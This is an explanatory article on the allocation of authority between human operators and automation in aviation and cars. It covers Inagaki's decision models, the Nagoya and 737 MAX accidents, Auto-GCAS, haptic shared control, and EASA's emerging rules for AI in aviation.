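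Suppose the automation aborts after every alert far below V1. It is wrong whenever the alert is false, so its expected loss is 0.20. The distrustful pilot wrongly continues after 5% of correct alerts and wrongly aborts after 30% of false ones, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. The trustful pilot's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.50, or about 0.12.

Now suppose the alert comes too late for anyone to stop in time. The automation correctly continues every time, so its loss is zero. The pilot knows the same rule but has a 10% chance of not realizing that it is too late. When that happens, the distrustful pilot aborts after 82% of alerts, which makes the overall loss 0.1 × 0.82 × 100 = 8.2. The trustful pilot's loss is 8.8.

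The pilot does better early by recognizing some false alerts, and the automation does better later because it does not misjudge whether there is time to stop. In this simplified version, the pilot's early advantage depends on how often alerts are false. If 99% of alerts were correct, the automation's early loss would fall to 0.01, while the distrustful pilot's would be about 0.05.

Inagaki concludes that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. In the model, the distrustful pilot, who continues when in doubt, never has a higher expected loss than the trustful one, which supports what pilots call being go-minded.

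In the final stage, Inagaki would let the automation continue the takeoff but never abort it, because no pilot would accept an automatic abort while trying to continue. Even this limited transfer of authority could start a struggle for control, with the pilot pulling the throttles back while the automation maintains takeoff thrust. The model does not account for such a struggle, because it assumes that whoever has authority gets control without conflict.

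### Would a better display be enough?

The pilot's disadvantage in the final stage comes from misjudging whether there is still time to stop, so displaying the answer in the cockpit might remove it. An engine-failure message means "abort" before V1 and "continue" after it, and the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In the model, this makes the expected losses of the automation and both pilots equal in the final stage. It does not remove the pilots' disadvantage in the previous stage, when only the automation can react quickly enough to stop by V1.

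Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found in an experiment that new messages advising the pilot what to do, such as "Abort", worked better than an engine failure caution. They also warned that such advice is "time-fragile" because it may be right when it appears but wrong by the time the pilot acts on it, which could reduce the pilot's trust in the automation. They proposed a display that would show this time limit.

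In a related experiment in a two-engine aircraft simulator, the same researchers varied the display, the timing of the failure and who had authority. Either the pilot always had full authority, or the computer could take over to continue the takeoff if it calculated that the pilot could no longer begin stopping before V1. The "Go" and "Abort" messages helped participants decide correctly, but Inagaki reports that some overruns still occurred when people had full authority, and none when the computer could take over.

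This is good evidence that a clear instruction does not guarantee a timely response. It is weaker evidence for giving the computer authority, because a computer that reliably prevents late aborts will almost by definition prevent the overruns they cause. Inagaki's summary also omits the number of overruns, so the size of the benefit is unclear. An airline would need to know how often a real system would force a takeoff that the pilot was right to abandon, for instance because the aircraft could not fly.

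### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

Inagaki and Sheridan apply the same reasoning to cars. If the car ahead slows rapidly and the driver behind has not braked, a computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. It first checks whether the traffic situation is dangerous and, if so, whether the driver is already braking. Either check may be wrong, and Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the errors are independent.

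Let *d* be the probability that the computer detects a real hazard, *n* the probability that it correctly detects that the driver is not braking, and *w* the probability that the driver responds to a warning in time. When a driver fails to brake for a real hazard, the probability of preventing an accident is:

- *d* × *n* × *w* with a warning
- *d* × *n* with automatic braking

Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because it does not depend on the driver's response. Let *f* be the probability that the computer detects a hazard on a safe road. If the driver is not braking, the probability of a false intervention is *f* × *n* for both designs.

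Inagaki and Sheridan use only symbols, but as an illustration, *d* could be 0.98, *n* 0.99, *w* 0.8 and *f* 0.02.

| | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of preventing an accident when the driver fails to brake | 0.776 | 0.970 |
| Chance of a false intervention on a safe road | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |

These figures, which seem to strongly favor automatic braking, do not reflect how rare real hazards are. Suppose the computer checks the road 10,000 times while the driver is not braking, and only one check involves a real hazard. On average, the computer will intervene correctly 0.97 times and wrongly 9,999 × 0.0198 = 198 times. That is about 204 wrong interventions for each correct one.

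The ratio would be even worse if most drivers braked for hazards without help. If only one driver in 100 failed to brake, there would be more than 20,000 wrong interventions for each one that was needed.

A warning system would produce just as many false alarms, so the false interventions alone are not a reason to prefer warnings. The experiments described earlier found that false alarms lower drivers' trust and delay their braking. After 204 false warnings, few drivers would still have an 80% chance of responding to the next one. If that chance fell to 40%, warnings would prevent only 38.8% of the accidents.

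However, false braking does more harm than a false warning, since another car may hit the braking car from behind. In the example, automatic braking prevents 0.194 more accidents per 10,000 checks than warnings do, but it also replaces 198 false warnings with 198 false brakings. Automatic braking is therefore worthwhile only if an accident does more than about 1,020 times the extra harm that a false braking does compared with a false warning. If the computer mistook a safe road for a dangerous one only once in 10,000 checks, there would be about one wrong intervention for each correct one, and the threshold would fall to about five times.

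Automatic braking has an advantage over warnings in reducing these errors. Inagaki and Sheridan note that the computer could judge the situation more accurately by waiting as long as possible and collecting more information. Delaying a warning leaves the driver less time to respond, but automatic brakes don't depend on the driver's response. A fair comparison might therefore assign automatic braking a lower false-hazard rate than warnings.

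Inagaki and Sheridan call automatic action "effective and indispensable" for avoiding accidents. Their formulas show that it is more effective when a driver has missed a real hazard. Whether a particular car should have it depends on how often hazards occur, how often the system detects them falsely, and how much harm each kind of error causes, none of which the formulas specify. In practice, the designer decides who has authority by choosing how certain the computer must be before it acts.

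### Blocking a driver's action

The computer in the braking example makes up for something the driver has not done. A harder case for automatic action is a driver who begins to change lanes while a faster car is approaching from behind in the next lane. Here Inagaki and Sheridan have the computer check the driver's behavior first. It infers that the driver intends to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the move is safe. If it is not, the computer has three options:

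| Response | What it does | Effect if the lane change was actually safe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the driver not to change lanes | Annoys the driver |
| Soft protection | Makes the steering wheel slightly stiffer, but the driver can push through | The driver has to use more force |
| Hard protection | Ignores the driver's steering for a short time | The driver loses the chance to change lanes |

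Hard protection prevents the most accidents because, unlike soft protection and warnings, it works even if the driver persists with the maneuver.

Rare hazards are less of a problem in this case, because the computer checks traffic only when it predicts a lane change. If one attempted lane change in 100 were dangerous, the detection rates in the braking example would produce about two wrong interventions for each correct one. However, predicting a lane change from glances is much less certain than detecting braking with a pedal sensor. If the prediction is wrong, a warning is annoying, but the driver may not notice silent protection because its force can be felt only when turning the wheel.

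People will not necessarily accept better protection. Itoh and colleagues wrote that acceptance of situation-adaptive autonomy was "not obvious" even where such autonomy was necessary for safety.

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared warnings with automatic action in driving-simulator experiments published in 2007 and 2008. The computer always judged the traffic and the driver correctly. Warnings were not effective enough when drivers disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept hard protection, which stopped them from changing lanes, although it prevented accidents better than a warning did.

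Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that takes over what they cannot do or have failed to do, but may resist one that prevents them from doing what they want. The computer made no errors in the experiments, so errors cannot explain the resistance, although drivers may still have expected some. This also means the experiments cannot show whether drivers would continue to accept automatic braking after many false interventions. The explanation is tentative because helping or blocking the driver was not the only difference between the two situations. One involved braking and the other steering, and drivers could not override the lane-change protection.

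Soft protection is a compromise that lets the driver take authority back. Inagaki (2011) writes in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* that drivers sometimes prefer it even though it may not prevent every dangerous action. Soft protection is also consistent with the guidelines of the Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a Japanese program involving government, industry and universities. Under these guidelines, drivers should be able to override an assistance system while it is operating.

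With soft protection, the driver and the computer push the steering wheel in opposite directions. This conflict stays small only if the computer's resistance does not keep growing the way the autopilot's did at Nagoya.

### Announcing an action before taking it

Automatic action can surprise an operator even when it is correct. To reduce this risk, Inagaki, Itoh and Moray added level 6.5 to Sheridan's scale in 1997. It falls between level 6, where the person can veto an action before the computer takes it, and level 7, where the person learns of the action only afterward. At level 6.5, the computer tells the person what it is about to do and then does it, without allowing a veto. Inagaki intended this level for emergencies in which the computer must act and there is no time to wait for an objection.

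Inagaki tested this level in the simulation of cruise control described earlier, in which drivers became less vigilant as their trust increased. He compared an alert alone (level 4), an alert followed by automatic braking if the driver did not respond in time (level 6), and an alert with immediate automatic braking (level 6.5). The alert alone led to significantly more accidents than either other design. This result depends on the assumption that drivers tend to become inattentive, so it shows what might happen if real drivers behaved the same way.

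The level also matters when automation hands authority back. Inagaki imagines a car with lane-keeping support whose computer detects that the driver has barely steered for a while. It could return the steering to the driver in several ways:

- **Level 4:** It tells the driver that he seems bored, and a drowsy driver may not respond.
- **Level 5:** It offers to let the driver steer, but keeps steering if there is no answer.
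- **Level 6:** It says that it will hand over in a few seconds unless the driver objects.
- **Level 7:** It hands over first and then tells the driver, who may not be ready.
- **Level 8 or higher:** It hands over silently.

The last option could leave nobody steering, because the driver would expect lane-keeping support to correct a drift toward the edge of the lane, but the system would be off. Situation-adaptive autonomy can therefore create the unclear responsibility it is meant to manage, because the operator has to notice every change of authority.

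An announcement does not fully solve this problem, because it takes time to understand. A driver who hears one in the last second before a collision may not be able to act on it. It may still help afterward, since a driver who knows why the car is braking has less reason to press the accelerator.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The clearest working example of situation-adaptive autonomy is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in fighter aircraft, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it warns the pilot to pull up. It does nothing more if the pilot makes a strong avoidance maneuver, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control, flies the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control. Inagaki describes this as a move from level 4 to level 6.

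The US Air Force introduced the system on its F-16s in 2014, and Lockheed Martin began integrating it into the F-35 in 2019. By then, the Air Force credited it with saving at least seven pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, says the system has reduced the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots.

These saves are stronger evidence than a simulation because real pilots were heading for the ground and survived. But calculating a save rate also requires the total number of dangerous dives, including those from which pilots would have recovered unaided. A full comparison with a warning would also have to count any unnecessary takeovers.

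Automatic authority is especially well suited to this case. A fighter pilot may be unconscious or too disoriented to use final authority. Pilots almost never intend to hit the ground, so the computer does not need an accurate model of the pilot's intentions. Terrain is also fixed and mapped, unlike cars in traffic. Finally, the system takes an action that the pilot has failed to take, which is the kind of help that drivers accepted in the simulator.

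The 737 MAX flights lacked most of these advantages. The pilots were conscious and opposing the automation, which was acting on a false sensor reading. A rule that gives automation authority in an emergency must include a way to confirm that the emergency is real.

Similar systems are spreading to other aircraft. *C.5.9 ATM Consideration*, from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), reports that manufacturers are increasingly installing technology that can change an aircraft's path without input from the crew. It is mainly meant for emergencies, such as the pilots' incapacitation. On an airliner, both the pilots and the controllers on the ground need to know who has authority, because the controllers have to keep other aircraft out of the way.

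### Responsibility without authority

Even accurate automation can leave an operator answerable for a decision the operator did not make. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, the engineer Amy Pritchett argues that people may delegate a task but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". Pritchett objects to systems in which the automation acts without constraint while a person has to detect subtle problems and take over instantly, often in situations they have rarely practiced. People are poor monitors, and most automation cannot detect when it has reached its limits and request help.

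This objection is strongest against automation that acts on its own most of the time and leaves the person to catch its errors. Auto-GCAS reverses these roles, since the pilot flies and the automation intervenes only when the pilot misses something. But both arrangements leave open who should be responsible for a wrong intervention. If hard protection stops a driver from swerving around a child, it would be unfair to hold the driver responsible for not swerving.

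Inagaki suggests that automation may take a life-saving action without a direct command if the operator approved such actions beforehand. This would preserve some human authority by moving the decision to a time when the operator can think about it. A fighter pilot who has trained with Auto-GCAS can give meaningful approval, because they know when the system will act and what it will do. The Lion Air crew could not have approved MCAS, because they did not know it existed. Car drivers are in between, since many know that their car can brake by itself but not under what conditions.

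Giving automation the final say may also change how people behave. Japanese regulators worried that drivers would stop paying attention if a car performed every safety action for them. Inagaki reported in 2011 that manufacturers were therefore offering automatic emergency braking in Japan only to reduce the damage from a collision, not to prevent one.

Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely too much on automatic emergency braking. Drivers rarely see the system work, so they have little experience on which to build trust. They would also gain almost nothing by relying on it, since it operates for only a few seconds, and they would be risking their lives. Adaptive cruise control is different because drivers use it daily and can relax or attend to other things while it works. Inagaki's argument is plausible but rests on what a sensible driver would do. A driver who looks at a phone may be relying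 on the emergency brakes without having weighed the risk.

Designers have reason to limit how often automation rescues people, because people can come to rely on it too much, but they also have reason to let it act when a person can't react in time. They can do both if the automation takes over only in rare emergencies and the person does the task the rest of the time. This is harder in an aircraft or car that already operates automatically for most of the journey, because the person who is supposed to have the final say may have had little to do before having to intervene.

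## Designs that prevent or end a contest

A rule about who has the final say is useful only if operators know when it applies and can act on it with the controls they have. Designers can make a contest less likely by showing who is responsible for each function and what the automation is about to do. They can also make the automation yield if a contest begins, or limit how strongly it can counteract the operator's inputs. Each remedy has drawbacks, and some create new ways to lose control.

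### Confirming who has control

"Who is in control?" combines several questions. *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming* (Palanque, 2025) separates five things that designers allocate between people and automation. The Nagoya accident shows why designers need to decide each one separately.

| What designers allocate | At Nagoya |
|---|---|
| Functions and tasks | The autopilots moved the stabilizer while the first officer moved the elevator |
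| Resources, including information | The stabilizer indicators were outside the pilots' normal view |
| Authority | The pilot could overpower the autopilots on the elevator but not on the stabilizer |
| Control transitions | Force on the column did not disconnect the autopilots in go-around mode |
| Responsibility | The crew answered for the whole flight path |

Palanque separates authority from control transitions because whoever gives up control may not decide who takes it next. For example, an autopilot that disconnects itself stops flying whether or not a pilot is ready.

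Two US certification rules for airliners cover what the crew can see. The first, 14 CFR 25.1329, which the FAA rewrote in 2006, requires the cockpit to indicate the autopilot's current mode, any armed modes, and automatic mode changes. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. The second, 14 CFR 25.1302, dates from 2013 and requires equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and to let the crew intervene. A control column that stops unwanted trim from the autopilot but not from MCAS is hard to reconcile with that wording. Neither rule can ensure that pilots look at the display, and pilots in the eye-tracking study often missed mode changes shown on it.

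To make clear who is flying, flight instructors in the United States teach a three-step exchange: the pilot giving up the controls announces it, the other pilot confirms taking them, and the first pilot confirms again. This exchange doesn't cover the condition of the aircraft. On the Lion Air flight, the first officer took over without learning that the captain had been trimming constantly. In a good handover, the pilot giving up the controls also mentions any correction that the new pilot will have to continue.

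Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2021), in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, list transfer of control in flight among the main human challenges for uncrewed aircraft and note a lack of incident data. Hobbs and Shively, in *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, describe two groups of problems. The first consists of interface problems that existing regulations or cockpit design principles might have prevented, and the second of problems for which suitable guidance may not exist. The lever in the Nogales crash adjusted a camera on one console and cut off fuel on another. This problem seems to belong in the first group, because designers of crewed cockpits have long tried to keep critical controls distinct.

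NASA set out to fill the gaps with research on pilot performance, communication with air traffic control, and station design, according to *The Development of Human Factor Guidelines for Unmanned Aircraft System Control Stations*. The research was meant to support routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. *New Practice for UAS Ground Control System Human Factors* describes a plan by ASTM, a standards organization, to define minimum requirements for such stations. It leaves stations that control several aircraft to other documents, although an operator with several vehicles has more transfers to keep track of.

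Confirmation takes time. At Nogales, the proposed lock on mismatched levers would have added a step during an emergency, but the delay would have been worth it to keep the engine running. In the last seconds before a collision, however, waiting for an acknowledgment could do more harm than the confusion it prevents.

### Showing intentions and limits

Clear responsibility does not correct a wrong belief about what the automation will do. Inagaki lists four things that an interface must enable a person to do:

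- recognize the automation's intention;
- understand why the automation has reached its conclusion;
- share its awareness of the situation;
- see the limits of its abilities.

Pilots asked for much the same information when airlines introduced automated flight controls. Barshi and colleagues recount that Earl Wiener observed pilots in the cockpit and found they wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how they had got into that state, and what it would do next. The question of how they got there adds to Inagaki's list. A pilot at Nagoya who could read "go-around" still needed to know that someone had engaged the autopilots after that mode became active.

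Small changes to a display can make an intention much clearer. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed the autopilot panel to show vertical speed with four digits, which made it harder to mistake for an angle such as 3.3 degrees. The enhanced ground proximity warning system partly explains its warnings by showing the surrounding terrain as dots colored by height relative to the aircraft, so a pilot who hears a warning can also see the mountain that triggered it.

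Limits are harder to show because they change during a flight. One candidate is a measure used by Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, which they call capacity for maneuver. If *u* is the amount of control the autopilot is applying and *u*ₘₐₓ is the most it can apply, the fraction left is:

*c* = 1 − |*u*|/*u*ₘₐₓ

The formula gives an early warning when applied to the China Airlines 747 that lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot could turn the control wheel up to about 22.9 degrees.

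| Time | Control wheel | Capacity left | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 69% | about 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | about 20° left | 13% | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 0% | about 3° left |

At 10:13:05 the aircraft was still almost level, but the autopilot was already applying nearly all the control it could. The captain disconnected it 105 seconds later. A gauge alone might not have helped, since the captain also overlooked the attitude indicator for most of a minute. An alert at, say, 20% would have been harder to miss, but turbulence could trigger it on ordinary flights. Airbus had this problem with the sound that signals stabilizer movement, and removed it from automatic flight after complaints that it sounded too often.

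Even a pilot who understands the situation may not respond properly, so designers also have to decide what happens when a person and the automation are already giving opposing control inputs.

### Letting force end automatic control

A pilot who pushes hard on the column almost certainly wants something other than what the autopilot is doing. Under 14 CFR 25.1329, the autopilot therefore "may not create a potential hazard when the flightcrew applies an override force". A matching requirement for the automatic thrust system would cover a case like Tahiti, where the pilot held back the thrust levers by hand. The rule also requires a quick-disconnect button on each pilot's control wheel.

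The rule specifies a result and lets the manufacturer choose the method. The FAA's guidance recommends that the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applies enough force to show that they intend to overpower it, but not when someone bumps the column while getting into a seat. Alternatively, the autopilot could stay engaged but stop trimming against the pilot. This would prevent the stabilizer from building up an opposing input, but the aircraft might head back toward the autopilot's target as soon as the pilot let go.

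The main remedy on the A300-600 was to require the software change that China Airlines had put off. With this change, a force of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. The stabilizer at Nagoya moved at about 0.39 degrees per second, so if the autopilots had disconnected five seconds after it began to move, it would have traveled about 2 degrees instead of 7. The first officer would have had much more elevator travel left.

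The change did not undo trim that the autopilot had already applied, so it worked only if the autopilot disconnected early. The Moscow incident showed that a late disconnection can leave the stabilizer far enough nose-up to pitch the aircraft almost vertically. The US rule addresses this by limiting the disturbance that a disconnection may cause. In normal conditions the disturbance must be minor, and after most failures the crew must still be able to recover without exceptional skill or strength.

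The old behavior remained below 400 feet, probably because an unintended disconnection is most dangerous close to the ground, especially during an automatic landing in fog, when the pilots may not be able to see the runway.

Unintended disconnections have killed people at higher altitudes too. In the 1972 Miami accident, a light force on the control wheel could turn off altitude hold. On March 23, 1994, a relief captain's 15-year-old son sat at the controls of an Aeroflot A310 over Siberia and held the wheel against the autopilot. After about half a minute, the autopilot stopped controlling the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, but otherwise stayed engaged. A light came on without a sound, and the pilots did not notice it. The aircraft rolled steeply and eventually crashed, killing all 75 people on board.

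The A310's autopilot gave way to force on the controls, as critics of the A300-600 wanted that aircraft's autopilot to do, but it disengaged only partly and without an audible warning. Regulation 25.1329 requires both a visual and an audible warning when the autopilot disengages. Raising the force needed to disengage the autopilot reduces accidental disconnections, but it gives a real contest between pilot and autopilot longer to develop. No force threshold can prevent both problems, so pilots need the warning to recover from the accidental disconnections that remain.

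### What changed on the 737 MAX

Yielding to the pilot's pull was not a simple option for MCAS, which existed partly to make the column feel heavier during that pull. Boeing instead made false activations less likely and limited their effect. The FAA made the changes compulsory in November 2020, before the aircraft returned to service in the United States:

- **Sensor comparison:** The software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight.
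- **One activation:** MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It cannot act again until the angle has returned to normal.
- **Limited movement:** MCAS cannot move the stabilizer so far that a pilot is unable to control the aircraft with the column alone.
- **Alerts and training:** An alert for disagreement between the sensors works on every aircraft, and pilots train for the failure in a simulator.

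On the Lion Air flight, the sensors differed by about 20 degrees, so the comparison would have disabled MCAS before it acted. The limit on repetition provides a second defense. If a pilot undid only 80% of the single movement, the aircraft would stay out of trim by the remaining fifth, instead of moving further out of trim with repeated activations.

Comparing two sensors reveals a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. Suppose each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other. A system that relies on one sensor will receive false data on one flight in 100,000. With two sensors, both will be wrong on only one flight in 10 billion, but at least one will be wrong on about one in 50,000. If the system shuts off when the sensors disagree, it will act on false data far less often but be unavailable about twice as often as a single-sensor system receives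 false data. This is worthwhile for MCAS, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency found the aircraft stable without it, but would not be for a function the aircraft needs in order to fly. Ice or a maintenance error could also affect both sensors, and if they were wrong by similar amounts, the comparison would not detect the error.

EASA's conditions for the aircraft's return in January 2021 also let crews silence a stick shaker that had activated falsely. This removed a distraction that had lasted throughout the Lion Air flight, but it allowed crews to turn off a stall warning they might later need.

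### Sharing control through the steering wheel

Disconnecting or switching off one controller ends a contest by leaving only the other in control. Force feedback keeps both active and lets each sense the force the other applies. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation apply forces to the same steering wheel, and the wheel's angle still directly determines the angle of the tires. Some cars already use haptic shared control for lane keeping.

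A simple version behaves like a spring. If the automation wants the wheel at angle *θₐ* and the driver holds it at *θ_d*, the driver feels a torque of:

*T* = *K*(*θ_d* − *θₐ*)

With an invented stiffness *K* of 0.2 newton-meters per degree, a disagreement of 10 degrees produces a torque of 2 newton-meters. The torque stays at that value while the disagreement lasts, whereas the opposition at Nagoya kept growing. The stiffness determines whether the driver or the system has more authority. At 1 newton-meter per degree, the driver would need 10 newton-meters to sustain the same disagreement, and a weaker or surprised driver might give in to a system that was wrong. But if the stiffness is too low, an inattentive driver may not notice the guidance. Eraslan and colleagues mention one design that adjusts the strength of the guidance to how firmly the person grips the control.

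De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate whether shared control is better than taking turns. They define shared control narrowly, as the person and the automation acting congruently on a task that either could perform alone. A warning system does not qualify, because the person still makes the decision and carries it out. A computer that stabilizes an aircraft no human could fly unaided does not qualify either. A contest is a failure of shared control by this definition, even though both sides are acting at once.

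The argument for sharing control starts from the problems with trading it. A driver who only supervises may lose track of the road or the automation's mode, get out of practice, and then have to take over just when the automation reaches its limits. Haptic control keeps the driver involved and better able to catch the automation's mistakes. One of the three researchers argues that haptic control may remedy these problems, while another argues that trading control is the most promising way to improve road safety. An earlier review by de Winter and Dodou supports the skeptic, since it found that shared control improved driving performance only slightly over manual control. Abbink and colleagues reply that better performance was never the main purpose of shared control.

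Some claimed weaknesses of trading control are also uncertain. Automated driving frees drivers from steering, which can improve their awareness if they have a reason to stay attentive. Evidence that automation erodes skill is mostly correlational, because a proper test would require one group to stop using the automation for a long time while another kept using it.

The dispute is unresolved because little research directly compares sharing control with trading it. De Winter and colleagues cite a review of 129 experiments on how fast drivers take over from automation and another of 189 studies on takeover warnings, but they name only two studies that tested sharing and trading side by side. They agree that trading works better in simple environments and sharing in moderately complex ones. This is plausible because automation rarely needs correction on an empty highway but may need it often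 on a winding road with occasional unclear markings, where a handover each time would be disruptive.

Neither trading control nor sharing it is clearly safer for preventing contests. Trading rules out opposing commands only if the automation fully releases control, and at every handover both sides or neither may take over. Sharing permits a little opposition all the time but makes it noticeable. Many cars combine the two. A driver with haptic steering and adaptive cruise control shares the steering and trades control of the speed, so the driver has to remember that pushing against the automation means different things at the wheel and at the pedals.

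### Tests of cooperation between pilot and autopilot

Eraslan and colleagues tried to make takeovers less abrupt. They point out that current autopilots may disengage when they become ineffective, which can return control to the pilot at the worst possible time. Their alternative uses the remaining capacity for maneuver as a signal to act earlier. They tested it in flight simulations with several university students trained by the experimenter and an airline pilot with 2,600 flight hours.

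In the simulated emergency, the control surfaces lost effectiveness, as they might after damage. In one arrangement, the person watched the remaining capacity and took over from the autopilot when it ran low. In the other, the autopilot kept flying, and the person gave it an estimate of how much effectiveness the controls had lost and a second number, *μ*, that determined how much control it held in reserve.

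The autopilot's normal command, *a*, can be too large for the control surface. Let *L* be the surface's limit and *δ* the fraction of it that serves as a buffer. When a positive command exceeds (1 − *δ*)*L*, the autopilot reduces it to:

*u* = [*a* + *μ*(1 − *δ*)*L*]/(1 + *μ*)

Suppose the limit is 20 degrees, the buffer is 25%, and the autopilot would normally command 25 degrees. The buffer then starts at 15 degrees, and *μ* has this effect:

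| *μ* | Surface angle | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20°, at the limit | 0% |
| 1 | 20° | 0% |
| 4 | 17° | 15% |
| 9 | 16° | 20% |

A higher *μ* keeps more control available for the next disturbance, but the aircraft follows its intended path less closely. The pilot chooses this trade-off and the autopilot carries it out, so they do not compete for the control surface.

In the simulations, basing the interaction on remaining capacity reduced tracking errors and left more capacity in reserve. Eraslan and colleagues call the work a first step, and tests with one professional pilot and a few trained students cannot show how airline crews would perform. Despite the paper's title, they tested trading and supervision but left out arrangements in which both sides act on the controls together, because nobody had shown that these help in a severe emergency. The results therefore support better-timed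 handovers more than simultaneous control.

### European rules for artificial intelligence in aviation

The remedies described so far depend on engineers being able to specify how the automation will behave. EASA (2026) explains in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that this behavior is harder to specify for software that learns from data, and that operators may trust the software's output too much or too little. The agency's 2023 roadmap sorts such systems by their relationship to the person using them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, lists the subdivisions.

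| Level | What the AI does | Subdivisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information without a link to decisions | None |
| 1 | Assists people | 1A general assistance; 1B help with decisions |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | 2A cooperation; 2B collaboration |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | 3A people can override it; 3B they cannot |

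In March 2024, EASA (2024) issued guidance for Level 2, which introduced the idea of "human-AI teaming". On November 10, 2025, the agency published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act and as a framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area's rules.

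On June 3, 2026, EASA released further draft guidance, with comments due by August 12. The draft adds Level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September, when developers demonstrated cockpit systems at an EASA event in Cologne, the agency was moving toward requirements for specific areas.

In this framework, a system's level of authority helps determine how much evidence its developer must provide. EASA's conference paper also calls for a "clear and workable human role", including responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and who remains responsible when automation is advanced. These questions would have been useful for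 MCAS, whose safety depended on pilots recognizing a failure they had not been told about. Regulators can use them to make a developer justify an allocation of authority, but the questions do not determine whose command should prevail in a conflict.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's article that people must remain the only decision-makers. It objects to any framework that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority, but it also wants regulators to hold AI to the same standards as other aircraft systems. These demands are difficult to combine because some of those systems already have limited authority. For example, stall protection on the A300-600 could add full thrust without the crew's approval. The association's stronger argument is that a system whose reasoning nobody can trace is unsuitable for such a role.

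EASA has moved over-reliance on AI from its ethics guidance to its human-factors guidance, according to Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. This groups the problem with displays, alerts and training, where designers can do more about it.

The current proposal also prohibits safety-related systems from continuing to learn while in operation. Developers have to retrain them separately and introduce each new version through a documented process. A system therefore cannot adapt to an unfamiliar situation during a flight, but it also cannot learn a response that differs from the behavior the pilot understood at takeoff. A new version can still behave differently on the next flight, so pilots need to know about changes that affect how they would intervene.
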